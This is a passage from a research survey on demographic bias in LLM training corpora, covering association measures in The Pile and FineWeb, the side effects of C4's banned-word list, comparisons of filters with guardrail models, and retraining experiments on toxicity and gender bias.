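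*SPAGBias* (2026) studies how models associate women and men with different places. It uses 15 words for each gender, including "mother" and "uncle". To correct for how often each gender's words occur, it counts the sentences that contain both a place and one of those words, then divides by the words' total occurrences. The score for women is the women's rate divided by the sum of the women's and men's rates.

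Suppose a corpus mentions men 20,000 times and women 10,000 times, and "kitchen" appears in 400 sentences with a mention of men and 300 with a mention of women. By raw count, men have 57% of the kitchen sentences. But the rates are 2% for men and 3% for women, so women's share after correcting for how often each group is mentioned is 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.02), or 60%. Both figures are correct, because kitchen sentences mention men more often but a mention of a woman is more likely to occur in one. A study that reports only raw counts could miss the stereotype.

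Equal numbers of words for women and men overall would not guarantee balance within occupations. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) examined the 2.1 million requests and answers that Ai2 used to teach Olmo 3 to follow instructions. In this data, which is not scraped web text, words for women outnumber words for men by 7.7%, but most of the 15 occupations checked lean male.

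Gadhia and colleagues used a classifier to judge which gender each text associates with an occupation. This should be more accurate than counting nearby pronouns. In "the plumber told her that the boiler was broken", a simple count would link "plumber" with women, even though "her" refers to the customer. To test whether a gender imbalance in these associations affects a model, *Rewriting History* (2025) swapped the pronouns in documents that mention certain professions.

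### Religious groups in The Pile

Gao and colleagues repeated their word test for six religious terms. "Radical" is among the 15 words most strongly associated with "Muslim", along with "Syrian", "guilty" and "bad". The list for "atheist" includes "rational", "scientific" and "skeptical", and the one for "Buddhist" includes "noble" and "beneficial". The words for "Jew" are the most hostile and include "demonic", "stupid" and "criminal".

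These lists are noisy. The top word for "Christian" is "Adrian", probably because Christian is also a first name. The list for "Buddhist" includes "udisplaycontext", which appears to be a fragment of code.

Word associations also don't show what the writer meant. The word most associated with "atheist" is "religious", although it rarely describes atheists. Gao and colleagues point out that the association reflects the kind of conversation in which people use the word "atheist". Similarly, a speech about "radical Muslims" and an article criticising that speech both add to the count for "radical".

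They also averaged the sentiment of the words that appear with each term. "Buddhist" had the highest average, followed by "Hindu", "Christian", "atheist", "Muslim" and "Jew". They suggest that "Jew" came last because of its history as an insult.

The choice of search term may greatly affect these results. Many writers prefer the adjective "Jewish", while antisemitic writers often use the noun "Jew". Dodge and colleagues' more favourable result in C4 was for "Jewish" and came from a different measure, so it does not contradict the low score for "Jew" in The Pile. That low score is better evidence that The Pile contains hostile text about Jewish people than that it portrays them negatively on the whole.

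A longer list of terms would depend less on any one word but would match more unrelated text. *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (2025) uses a language model to write such lists and gives it examples to imitate. The example for Christians includes "orthodox", which would also match text about Orthodox Jews. The example for Buddhists includes "monk" and "nun", which in English-language text must often refer to Christians.

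*Mechanistic Interpretability with SAEs* (2025) looked indirectly for links between religion and crime. It identified features in several models that respond to a particular religion, collected the texts that activate them most strongly, and searched those texts for 12 words such as "terrorism" and "shooting". For one version of Google's Gemma 2, the words matched 3.46% of the texts for Islam, 2.44% for Christianity and 2.20% for Judaism. Islam had the highest rate in most of the models, but Hinduism had a higher rate than Islam in GPT-2 small and Llama 3.1 8B. These results are only weak evidence about training data, because texts that strongly activate a feature are not a random sample of any corpus.

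### Dating pages in FineWeb

Penedo and colleagues analyzed FineWeb with a different measure, TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), which gives a word a high weight in a document if it is frequent there and appears in few other documents. In its simplest form, the weight is the word's share of all words in the document multiplied by log(N/n), where N is the total number of documents and n is the number that contain the word.

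Suppose "dating" makes up 10 of the 200 words on a page and appears in one of every 100 pages in the corpus. Its weight is 0.05 × ln(100), or about 0.23. If "the" also appears 10 times on the page, its weight is close to zero, because nearly every page contains it and ln(1) is 0.

They took every document in the sample that contained a given religious term and calculated the TF-IDF of the other words in those documents. They then subtracted an average from each word's score to find words unusually tied to one religion. They describe this as an average over all the other words, but the published numbers match the average of the same word's scores across the six religious terms.

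The six scores for "dating" add up to .856, so their average is .143. The table shows each term's published difference from that average. The last column repeats the calculation without "atheist", which lowers the average a lot.

| Religious term | TF-IDF of "dating" | Difference from the average of all six | Difference from the average without "atheist" |
|---|---|---|---|
| jewish | .212 | +.069 | +.043 |
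| christian | .192 | +.049 | +.023 |
| muslim | .164 | +.021 | −.005 |
| hindu | .146 | +.004 | −.023 |
| buddhist | .133 | −.009 | −.036 |
| atheist | .009 | −.134 | not included |

Comparing all six terms makes "dating" look skewed towards "muslim". Removing "atheist" from the comparison eliminates the skew, even though the text is the same. A positive difference therefore means only that the association is stronger than for the other terms the researchers chose.

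The raw scores are more informative. For "christian", "dating" scores .192, while "christian" itself scores only .077. "Dating" also outscores the religious term for "jewish", "muslim" and "hindu". Dating sites are almost certainly the cause. "Singles", "personals", "site", "chat" and "meet" also score much higher for the five religions than for "atheist", and Penedo and colleagues give "christian dating" and "jewish singles" as typical phrases.

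Dating sites often list several religions on one page, which would explain why the scores are high for all five. Their pages are also repetitive, and TF-IDF gives repeated words higher scores. Many dating sites evidently got past FineWeb's blocklist of adult sites.

A relatively small number of repetitive pages can strongly affect the average, so these scores don't show that the web mainly portrays Jewish people as looking for partners. Those pages may also hide other patterns. The published list of words most skewed towards "muslim" contains "women", "sex", "girls" and "mature" but no words for violence. This doesn't show that FineWeb lacks the association with "radical" found in The Pile, especially as the test of The Pile covered only adjectives and adverbs, not nouns such as "terrorism".

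The word "God" shows the same problem as "religious" did in The Pile. It scores .080 for "atheist" and .026 for "christian", presumably because people who write about atheism often argue about God, while "christian" also appears on many pages that have little to do with belief.

The differences for gender are much smaller. "Dating" scores .015 for "woman" and .009 for "man", and "god" scores .012 for "woman" and .018 for "man". Penedo and colleagues describe FineWeb's biases as not strong overall. They also tested "non-binary", which is closely associated with "gender", "trans" and "queer". These associations probably come from pages that discuss gender identity, because a page about a non-binary chemist may never use the term.

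FineWeb-Edu, the educational subset, has fewer associations with dating and more with history and health. "Man" is associated with "god" and, more weakly, with "war", "great" and "king". The words linked to "woman" include "pregnancy", "cancer", "mother", "children" and "family". Filtering for educational pages seems to have replaced one skewed portrayal of men and women with another. Each page may still be accurate, since history books cover many kings and medical sites need to explain pregnancy. Penedo and colleagues did not publish the equivalent scores for religious terms in FineWeb-Edu.

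### Why two studies disagree about sentiment

Gao and colleagues also tested how The Pile portrays racial groups. They searched for phrases such as "black man" and "white woman", because "black" and "white" alone often don't refer to race. The average sentiment of the surrounding words was −0.148 for black people, −0.114 for white people, −0.028 for Asian people and −0.024 for Hispanic or Latino people.

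All four averages are negative, which seems odd. Gao and colleagues suspect that the search phrases are responsible, since news reports often describe a suspect as, for example, "an Asian man". The words most associated with the phrases for black people include "unarmed", "civil", "criminal" and "scary", which fits reports of crime, police shootings and civil rights. "Cervical" and "medical" are on the list for Hispanic people, probably because medical papers make up a large part of The Pile and often report results by ethnic group.

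Elazar and colleagues later measured sentiment in nine corpora, including The Pile, and got a different result. For most gender, religious and racial terms, the sentences mentioning them were neutral or mildly positive on average. Both studies covered The Pile, so differences between corpora cannot fully explain the discrepancy. Elazar and colleagues think the likely cause is that they scored whole sentences, while Gao and colleagues scored the individual words that most often appeared with each term.

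An invented example shows how this could reverse the result. Suppose ten sentences mention an Asian man. Seven are neutral and score 0. Two each contain one word of praise and score +0.5. The last describes a murder and scores −0.8, with six negative words each scoring −0.8. The sentence average is +0.02. But if all the words are pooled, the praise adds 1.0 and the murder subtracts 4.8, so the average is negative however many neutral words are in the pool.

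Averaging by sentence limits the influence of a few violent reports, while averaging by word shows how much emotive vocabulary surrounds a group. Neither is a definitive measure of a corpus's sentiment, so comparing groups within a study is safer than relying on whether a score is above or below zero.

The comparison for black people does hold up. Elazar and colleagues found that sentences with phrases about black people were more negative than the rest in all nine corpora, and black people also had the lowest average among the racial groups in Gao and colleagues' study. The sentence scores may be flawed, because some sentiment dictionaries treat "black" as a negative word because of uses such as "a black mood", and Elazar and colleagues do not mention removing the racial terms before scoring. But Gao and colleagues measured the surrounding words and got the same ranking, so this is unlikely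 to account for the whole difference.

### Other languages

The corpus counts above are all for English, and the methods are not easy to apply to other languages. German nouns for occupations usually show the person's gender, as in "Lehrer" (male teacher) and "Lehrerin" (female teacher), so a simple count of the words in texts about women would mostly find feminine nouns. *Exploring Gender Bias in Large Language Models* strips the gendered endings before comparing words. It applied this method to model-written text, but the same step would be necessary for a German web corpus.

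*BhashaKritika* (2025) offers some evidence on religion in Hindi, although it too concerns generated text (textbook-style passages intended for pretraining). It scores words by whether they are more closely associated with Islam or Hinduism. The words for "radical" (.153) and "extremist" (.131) lean towards Islam, while those for "spiritual" (.168), "holy" (.105) and "kind" (.101) lean towards Hinduism.

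The pattern is not uniform, since "aggressive" leans slightly towards Hinduism and "peaceful" slightly towards Islam. Vocabulary may also explain part of the pattern, because the Hindi words for "spiritual" and "holy" in the list come from Sanskrit, and writers may use them more in Hindu contexts regardless of their opinion of either religion. This would not explain the scores for "radical" and "extremist", which resemble the association with "radical" in The Pile.

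BhashaKritika also reports an attempt to reduce the bias in these passages. Afterwards, the score for "radical" fell from .153 to .152, and the score for "extremist" fell from .131 to .130. The score for "terrorist" fell further, from .081 to .073, but the word still leaned towards Islam.

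## What the filters remove and what they miss

Before training, developers discard most of the web text they collect. Some of their filters target harmful pages, while others select for good writing and remove harmful pages only incidentally. Filters can miss abusive text and remove harmless text. Removing harmless text matters more when it is mostly by or about particular groups.

### Types of filter

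The filter that takes the least computation is a blocklist of web addresses, which doesn't involve checking a page's text. UT1, a common choice, is a set of lists that schools use to control what pupils can open. According to *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022), its adult section has about 3.7 million entries, and its maintainer updates it two or three times a week. Entries can cover a whole site or a single address, so the list can block pornographic pages on a social network without blocking the whole network. It is little use against a hateful comment under a news article, because blocking the address would also remove the article.

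Word lists and toxicity classifiers filter on the text itself, and developers who use them have to decide how much to remove at a time. C4's filter removed a whole page if it contained one listed word, whereas Ai2's classifiers for Dolma remove single sentences. A classifier's threshold can make an even bigger difference. When Ai2 tested two thresholds on Dolma, 0.4 removed 5.5–7.3% of the text and 0.0004 removed 29.1–34.9%. Ai2 chose 0.4 because the stricter threshold would have left the corpus too small.

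A quality filter is instead meant to keep pages that resemble a chosen collection of writing, such as Wikipedia. It does not check for harm, so it can keep a fluent racist essay and discard a harmless recipe written in broken sentences. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* argues that treating any collection as high quality involves a language ideology, meaning a belief about whose way of writing is good.

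### Where C4's word list came from

The C4 list began at the stock photo website Shutterstock, whose *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words* (2012) collects terms that the company didn't want its search box to suggest to customers. In the accompanying notes, Shutterstock calls the choice of words subjective and invites people to add more. Its test for including a word is "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?" Listing "sex" makes sense by that test, since a photo agency loses little if its search box doesn't finish the word, but removing every web page that contains "sex" is a much bigger step.

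Google's engineers took that step mostly because they had no better option. In *9 Ways To See A Dataset*, Orr reports a July 2022 interview with one of C4's creators. The team had nine engineers, none responsible for data quality. They were reluctant to decide what counted as harmful, and Google would not have let them publish their own list. Using an existing public list avoided both problems. The creator called it "the best bad option" and described the result as "bone-headed filtering". The team had half expected the filter to remove text about marginalised people but had not intended it to. This is one person's account, given three years after the event.

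### What the list removed

Dodge and colleagues started this line of research by rebuilding C4 without the word list and comparing the two versions. The version without the list has 395 million pages and 198 billion tokens, while the version with it has 365 million pages and 156 billion tokens. The list removed about 8% of the pages but 21% of the text. The removed pages averaged about 1,400 tokens, compared with about 430 for the pages that stayed. If a single word is enough to remove a page, the list is more likely to remove long pages, whatever their topic.

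Dodge and colleagues sorted a random sample of 100,000 removed pages into 50 clusters with similar vocabulary. Only 16 clusters were largely sexual, and they held 31% of the pages. Others covered science, medicine, health, law and politics. The other 69% of pages could still include harmful ones, because this method groups pages by subject, and a cluster about politics could contain racist rants as well as court reports.

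To find out which groups lost the most text, they searched for 22 sets of terms for gender, sexual orientation, race and religion. They then calculated the pointwise mutual information between each set's presence on a page and the page's removal. This is the logarithm of the ratio between how often two things occur together and how often they would if they were unrelated. Suppose the list removed 8% of all pages but 32% of those that mention "bisexual". The score would be ln(0.32/0.08), or about 1.4. A score of zero would mean that pages with the term were removed at the same rate as pages overall.

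Terms for sexual orientation, including "lesbian", "gay" and "heterosexual", had the highest scores. Much of the removed text with these terms was evidently pornographic or offensive. In samples that the researchers read, 22% of the removed pages mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were harmless, and several of these were about same-sex relationships. Each sample had only about 50 pages, so either figure could easily be off by ten percentage points.

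The gaps between dialects were larger. Dodge and colleagues estimated each page's dialect using a program trained on 60 million tweets. The list removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in White-aligned English.

The program may have exaggerated these gaps. Tweets contain a lot of casual swearing, so the program could have learned to treat some of the listed words as signs of a dialect. For example, the list includes a reclaimed spelling of a racial slur, which many people find less offensive when a Black speaker uses it. The program would be more likely to classify a page with that word as African American English, and the list would always remove the page.

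The word list is also not the main reason C4 has so little African American English. Only 0.07% of its pages were classified as African American English, and restoring the 42% of such pages that the list removed would raise the share to about 0.11%. Most of the shortage must therefore come from what Common Crawl collected, from C4's other filters, or from the program's failure to recognise the dialect outside Twitter.

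Dodge and colleagues recommended against using word lists to filter web text, partly because the lists also miss abuse that contains no listed word. Orr cites a Washington Post count of more than 72,000 uses of "swastika" in C4, although the word is on C4's blocklist. Someone may have added the word after Google built the corpus.

### Seven filters and the people they remove

In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) surveyed 55 technical reports and tested seven filters on the same text. They took five samples of about 103,000 English pages each from Common Crawl's August 2024 release and used software to find people's names. They matched the names with Wikipedia and its companion database, Wikidata, to look up each person's gender and origin. Each sample had about 128,000 mentions of people they could identify, and 21.5% of these mentions were of women.

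Stranisci and Hardmeier then ran each filter and counted the mentions it removed. Two of the filters were word lists, and three were classifiers, including profanity-check, which scored The Pile. The other two were quality filters that they trained to distinguish Wikipedia or OpenWebText text from random web pages. They use "post-colonial" for people from outside the West and for minorities within it, such as African Americans.

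| Filter | Western women | Western men | Post-colonial women | Post-colonial men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 word list | 4.2% | 2.3% | 3.0% | 1.6% |
| Hatebase word list (shortened) | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Perspective | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| Dolma classifier | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| profanity-check | 0.89% | 0.21% | 0.52% | 0.22% |
| Quality filter (Wikipedia) | 12.7% | 15.1% | 11.2% | 17.2% |
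| Quality filter (OpenWebText) | 33.1% | 44.6% | 33.4% | 42.6% |

All five filters that target harmful text removed a larger share of mentions of women than of men. The C4 list removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. The difference for Perspective was negligible, at about four mentions of Western women per sample.

The occupations of the people removed suggest that much of the gap comes from sexual text, which developers wanted to remove. Among Western women, the filters removed pornographic actors most often, although that isn't one of the group's five most common occupations in the samples. "Model" was among the top five for post-colonial women. For men, the occupations the filters removed most were nearly the same as the most common ones overall. Stranisci and Hardmeier accept that removing sexual text isn't necessarily bad, but it still makes women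 scarcer in the corpus.

Some matches were plainly wrong. The most frequent matches with the Hatebase list include "married to" and "of white". One of the most frequent matches with the C4 list is "dick", which is also a man's first name. Such false matches may have removed text about some men and made the gap between men and women look smaller than it is.

The quality filters removed far more text than the banned-word lists did, and they removed a larger share of the mentions of men than of women. Using only the C4 word list would lower women's share of the mentions from 21.5% to 21.2%, while using only the OpenWebText quality filter would raise it to 24.7%. A filter that isn't designed to remove harmful text can therefore change the gender balance of a corpus much more than a list of banned words does.

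The quality filters did little to remove abuse. The Wikipedia filter kept 85% of all sentences and over 90% of those the other filters had flagged. The OpenWebText filter kept 55% of all sentences and 69.3% of the flagged ones. Flagged sentences made up a slightly larger share of the text after either filter. Luccioni and Viviano looked at whole pages of every kind, and their results suggested that a quality filter would remove a lot of pornography. This experiment counted only sentences that name someone with a Wikidata entry, and pornographic spam probably names few such people.

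The classifiers also flagged different sentences. Perspective flagged 459, profanity-check 2,155 and the Dolma classifier 2,649. Profanity-check flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that the Dolma classifier flagged. A developer who picks one of these tools is therefore choosing which kind of harm to remove, perhaps without realising it.

The percentages in the table probably understate the C4 list's actual effect, because Stranisci and Hardmeier applied it to individual sentences, while Google removed every page that contained a listed word. The experiment also covers only people well known enough to have a Wikidata entry, most of whom are Western men.

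The paper wrongly states that Gao and colleagues used profanity-check to remove toxic text from The Pile, an earlier corpus. They used it only to document what the corpus contained, and they left the flagged text in.

### Filters compared with guardrails

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, June 2026) extended the comparison to guardrail models, which are separate models that check a deployed system's prompts or answers and block those they classify as unsafe. The audit covers Meta's Llama Guard 3, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, and MD-Judge, which comes from an academic safety benchmark. It compares them with the C4 list, the Hatebase list, the Dolma classifier and HateBERT, a classifier built on posts from Reddit communities banned for abuse.

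The audit measures agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance. If two raters agree on a share *p* of cases and would agree on a share *c* by chance, kappa is (*p* − *c*) / (1 − *c*). The correction matters when one answer is much more common than the other. For example, two filters that each flag a random 5% of sentences will agree on about 90% of them because both pass nearly everything, but their kappa will be zero.

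MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard had a kappa of 0.60 with each other, while Llama Guard reached only 0.34 with MD-Judge and 0.30 with Qwen3Guard. Among the filters, the C4 list agreed most with the guardrails, at about 0.50 with MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard and 0.25 with Llama Guard. The other three filters had only weak agreement with any guardrail. The C4 list, which was written for a search box, probably agreed with the guardrails more than a hate speech classifier did because it is mostly about sex, which guardrails also flag.

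Each guardrail also flagged between 3,921 and 10,800 (1.5–4.2%) of the 257,210 sentences that every filter had passed. About two thirds of Llama Guard's flags were for intellectual property or privacy, which none of the filters is meant to detect. But MD-Judge flagged 2,948 sentences for toxicity or harmful portrayals of groups, which the filters are meant to detect. The filters probably missed some of these, though MD-Judge may have flagged others by mistake.

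Stranisci and colleagues then looked at sentences that mention people of different genders. The table shows the share each system flagged, except for HateBERT, which flagged almost nothing.

| System | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 word list | 48.5% | 76.8% | 47.3% | 61.4% |
| Hatebase word list | 5.7% | 3.5% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| Dolma classifier | 23.0% | 20.5% | 23.5% | 25.5% |
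| Llama Guard 3 | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% |

The C4 list and all three guardrails flagged transgender mentions much more often than cisgender ones, and women more often than men. But the Hatebase list and the Dolma classifier flagged transgender mentions slightly less often than cisgender ones, and Llama Guard and MD-Judge flagged non-binary people less often than men. The paper's conclusion that all the systems over-flag marginalised groups is therefore too broad.

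Stranisci and colleagues calculated these rates only among sentences that at least one of the four filters had already flagged, not among all sentences on the web, and this could distort the comparison between groups. Suppose a corpus has 10,000 sentences about cisgender people and 10,000 about transgender people, and at least one filter flags 1,000 of the first and 500 of the second. If the C4 list flags 485 of the 1,000 and 384 of the 500, its rates are 48.5% and 76.8%, as in the table. But it would remove 4.85% of all the sentences about cisgender people and only 3.84% of those about transgender people. The true gap could just as easily be larger than the table suggests.

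The published numbers also don't quite fit this description of the sample. If every sentence was flagged by at least one filter, the four filters' rates for any group should add up to at least 100%, but for cisgender mentions they total only 77.3%. Perhaps the thresholds changed between selecting the sentences and calculating the rates.

The most extreme result is for sentences that mention Central Americans. The C4 list flagged 99.3% of them, Qwen3Guard 98.7% and Llama Guard 95.9%, while the Dolma classifier flagged only 8.1%. Rates so close to 100% suggest that many of the sentences came from a few repetitive sources, such as sex advertisements, so the rates probably reveal little about how the filters treat ordinary text about Central Americans.

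Two linguistics students also read 500 of the sentences and decided whether to remove each one. They would have kept 88.5% of those that a filter flagged and 91.3% of those that a guardrail flagged. For instance, the Dolma classifier flagged a description of how to examine a wart. The students' most common reason for keeping a sentence was that it gave practical information, followed by its value as a political viewpoint.

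The 88.5% figure is not the filters' error rate. The researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which filters and guardrails disagreed, and these are likely to be harder than average. They also asked the students to weigh the harm of keeping a sentence against the harm of removing it, so a student could find a sentence offensive and still keep it.

Two students are also too few to represent readers in general. They agreed on 85% of the sentences, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.46 because both kept most of the sentences. Their reasons were not always consistent either. One comment was in favor of removing an advertisement for webcam performers because it objectifies sex workers, while another was in favor of keeping an escort agency's advertisement because some sex workers might feel unrepresented without it.

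### The case for filtering

Leaving the data unfiltered has drawbacks too, because harmful pages stay in it. Mendu and colleagues labelled 4.1% of Common Crawl pages as promoting harm, which would be about 15 million pages in a corpus the size of C4. Some are clearly harmful. Of the toxic pages on self-inflicted harm, 91% concerned extreme dieting or suicidal thoughts. Smuggling and hacking made up most of the toxic pages on illegal activities.

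The C4 list was crude, but it removed much of what it was meant to. If the clusters Dodge and colleagues found are representative, around nine million of the removed pages were largely sexual.

Counting lost mentions is also a flawed measure of fairness, because it treats every mention as worth keeping. A sentence about women from a pornographic site adds to the count but makes the corpus's portrayal of women more lopsided. Losing a page about same-sex marriage is a clearer harm, because the remaining text about gay people becomes more sexual on average.

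Some newer filters, such as the HarmFormer classifier from Mendu and colleagues, are designed to let developers remove pages that promote harm and keep those that only discuss it. Most of HarmFormer's false alarms, however, are pages that report someone else's hateful statement, so it might remove some of the journalism it is supposed to keep.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes a filter design that needs less computation, though its developers built it to remove hazardous technical knowledge, not abuse. Pages containing fewer than two terms from a word list, about 92% of the total, stay in the corpus without further checks. A classifier then selects which of the remaining pages to remove. The classifier needed about 0.83% as much computation as training the model.

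The same design could work for offensive text. A medical page with several listed words would get a second check, whereas C4's rule would delete it immediately. But the classifier would need to recognise context well, and a hateful page with no listed words would never reach it.

### What open corpora use now

Developers of recent open corpora seem to prefer address blocking and classifiers to word lists. For *Olmo 3* (2025), Ai2 started with 252.6 billion pages and removed those whose addresses contained banned words or parts of words. It took the terms from FineWeb and RefinedWeb, the corpus behind the Falcon models. This step removed 2.3 billion pages, or 0.9%. All the rule-based steps together, most of them unrelated to harm, removed 76%.

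*From Data to Device* (2026), about a small German-first model for phones, uses the UT1 address lists to block adult sites, malware, phishing and fake news. It mentions the C4 word list only as an optional part of the older pipeline. Address lists avoid the C4 list's worst mistakes, since they are unlikely to include a clinic's website. But they can't remove hate speech from sites that also host ordinary text, or separate a news report from the comments below it.

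For the Swiss model *Apertus* (2025), developers trained separate toxicity classifiers for nine languages, including English, Chinese and German. The training labels covered gender, religious and racial bias as well as violence and abuse, and a text counted as toxic if it scored above zero on any of them. The filter removed the 5% of pages with the highest toxicity scores in each language.

Removing a fixed percentage of pages in each language avoids comparing scores that aren't comparable across languages, but it doesn't adjust for how much toxic text each language has. If the filter removes 5% of pages, even a perfect classifier would remove three harmless pages for every two toxic ones when 2% of pages are toxic, and would leave three of every eight toxic pages in place when 8% are.

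The *Apertus* developers did not apply this filter to FineWeb-Edu or a similar educational corpus, reasoning that selecting educational pages had already filtered them. That is plausible but worth checking, because the quality filters in Stranisci and Hardmeier's experiment kept most of the text that other tools had flagged. The toxicity filter also does not cover the other 1,800 or so languages in the training data.

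## Experiments that change the data and retrain the model

Filtering training data affects users only if it changes the model trained on that data. Retraining experiments test whether it does. If two models differ only in their data, any difference in output larger than the usual variation between training runs must come from the data. Most of the models in these experiments have fewer than 2 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and the largest have about 7 billion.

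### Producing toxic text and recognising it

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), Longpre, Yauney and colleagues trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters each on different versions of C4 and The Pile. They used C4 without its banned-word filter. They scored documents with Perspective and removed those that scored above a threshold, which they lowered in steps from 0.95 to 0.3.

The researchers measured toxic output by giving each model the beginnings of texts, some about gender, race or religion, and counting the continuations that Perspective rated as toxic. They measured how well each model recognised offensive and hateful text by training it further on labelled examples, then testing it on new ones.

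Stricter filtering reduced both the model's toxic output and its ability to recognize toxic text. A reverse filter, which removed the documents with the lowest toxicity scores, produced the best results on every recognition test. A model that has seen few insults has presumably had less chance to learn how they differ from other text. Developers of moderation tools may therefore want training data with more toxic text than would suit a chatbot.

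The filters also affected question answering on subjects unrelated to toxicity. The table shows the average change for models trained on C4, compared with a model trained on the whole corpus.

| Documents removed from C4 | Data kept | Change in question answering |
|---|---|---|
| Least toxic | 92% | +1.7% |
| Toxicity above 0.95 | 98% | +0.2% |
| Toxicity above 0.7 | 86% | −1.2% |
| Toxicity above 0.3 | 61% | −2.7% |
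| Lowest quality, mildest filter | 91% | +2.5% |
| Lowest quality, strictest filter | 46% | +0.7% |

Longpre and colleagues suggest that the toxicity filters may have hurt performance by shrinking the corpus. But the strictest quality filter removed more than half of the data and average performance still rose slightly, so which documents are removed clearly matters. Documents with high toxicity scores in C4 were about 2.5 times as long as average and scored higher for text quality than those with low toxicity scores. The differences in performance are small, though, and the cost of pretraining ruled out repeated runs.

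Quality filtering, which removes badly written pages, improved recognition but unexpectedly increased toxic output. One possible reason is that The Pile's books score high for quality but also contain the most profanity and sexual content. Leaving out the books, about 7% of the data, lowered the toxic output score by 6.2%, while leaving out Common Crawl, about 27%, lowered it by 2.1%. Much of the 6.2% comes from a single test in which the margins of error overlap, so the result only weakly supports this explanation. A reverse quality filter, which removed the best-written documents, also increased toxic output.

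Using Perspective both to filter the data and to judge the output is circular. If Perspective wrongly treats the word "gay" as a sign of toxicity, the filter removes harmless pages that contain it, and the model then scores better for avoiding the word.

### What human raters found

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind used human raters to check for this problem in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021). They trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on C4 text filtered with much stricter Perspective thresholds. Each model wrote 25 continuations per prompt, and the table shows how often at least one of the 25 scored above 0.5 for toxicity.

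| Documents removed | Documents kept | No prompt | Non-toxic prompt | Toxic prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 16% | 44% | 87% |
| Toxicity above 0.2 | 85% | 9% | 28% | 63% |
| Toxicity above 0.1 | 57% | 11% | 20% | 56% |
| Toxicity above 0.05 | 22% | 4% | 17% | 41% |

Even the mildest filter made a big difference. The human raters agreed that filtering reduced toxicity, so Perspective's errors could not fully explain the improvement. But after strong detoxification, the raters judged most of the continuations that Perspective scored as very likely to be toxic to be harmless. Of the continuations from the most heavily filtered model that scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay".

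The filtered models were also worse at predicting text. With the strictest filter, the loss (the average penalty per token) rose by 7% on the least toxic C4 documents and by 34% on the most toxic. Overall, the model did about as well as an unfiltered one less than a third of its size. A toxicity classifier built on the model's internal representations also got worse, with its F1 score (which combines precision and recall) falling from 0.78 to 0.73.

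This decline was uneven across groups. The unfiltered model predicted Wikipedia sentences about female and male actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412, but filtering raised the loss more for the sentences about women. Among ethnic groups, the loss increased most for text about Hispanic Americans, which the unfiltered model had predicted best. Before filtering, tweets in African American English had a higher loss than tweets in White-aligned English (5.53 against 4.77), and filtering widened the gap.

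A model with a higher loss on a dialect is not necessarily more toxic when prompted in that dialect. When the prompts were tweets, Perspective flagged at least one continuation from the most filtered model as toxic for 22% of prompts in African American English and 14% in White-aligned English. Human ratings of the model's continuations showed no clear difference, with average toxicity scores of 0.02 (standard error 0.03) for African American English and 0.04 (standard error 0.04) for White-aligned English.

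Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found a similar pattern in GPT-2 medium. Only one of the four methods they tested retrains the model, using comments that annotators had marked as non-toxic. The others change how the model picks its words or which answer it returns. Retraining reduced the model's ability to predict harmless tweets more when they were in African American English, or contained words such as "gay" and "Muslim", than when they were in White-aligned English.

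One proposed explanation for the damage is the labelled data. Annotators who don't know African American English often mistake it for abuse, and many abusive comments name minorities. A model trained only on the "non-toxic" comments therefore sees less of the dialect and fewer mentions of those groups. If that is right, the damage comes largely from inaccurate labels, and better classifiers could reduce it.

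*Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration* (2021) used an existing language model and trigger phrases written by researchers to find and remove undesirable documents. Models trained on the remaining text were less toxic but did slightly worse on standard tests. One of those tests contains words found on common blocklists, so filtering may lower a model's score by making it less likely to predict those words.

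### Pronouns, toxic sentences and bias

Swapping pronouns is a more precise change than removing toxic pages, which alters many things at once, including topics and document length. For *Pythia* (2023), from EleutherAI, researchers took copies of four models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, saved shortly before the end of training on The Pile. They repeated the last 7% of training on the same text in the same order, but replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones. For a model with 1.4 billion parameters, they also repeated the last 21% this way.

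The models were tested on WinoBias, a set of sentences that each contain two occupations and a pronoun. An invented example is "The mechanic phoned the nurse because she was late". A biased model is more likely to link "she" to the nurse, whatever the sentence means. The swap reduced this bias at every model size, and the largest model then leaned against the stereotype. Bias also fell on a second test, CrowS-Pairs, but those results were noisy. General language ability declined only slightly.

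This is strong evidence that pronoun frequencies in the text affect a model's gender bias. It doesn't show how to train a fair model, because the new text was lopsided in the other direction.

*Rewriting History* repeats the test on Ai2's OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. The researchers changed pronouns only in documents that mention an occupation for which the model already showed bias. If the model favoured "he", they made the pronouns in those documents feminine, and vice versa. Identical training runs gave slightly different results, so the researchers ran each condition three times. Bias fell for both stereotypically male and female occupations.

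The smaller OLMo model changed more than the larger one, whereas *Pythia* had suggested that the effect grows with model size. However, the smaller OLMo model trained on altered text for 500 steps and the larger one for only 150, which could easily account for the difference.

Toxic text may also contribute to bias. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) uses the corpus from BabyLM, a competition to train models on at most 100 million words. About 3.4% of the corpus's sentences were toxic or hateful. Deleting them reduced bias significantly and hurt performance slightly. Deleting the same number of harmless sentences hurt performance about as much but did not reduce bias as much, so the improvement did not come just from having less text.

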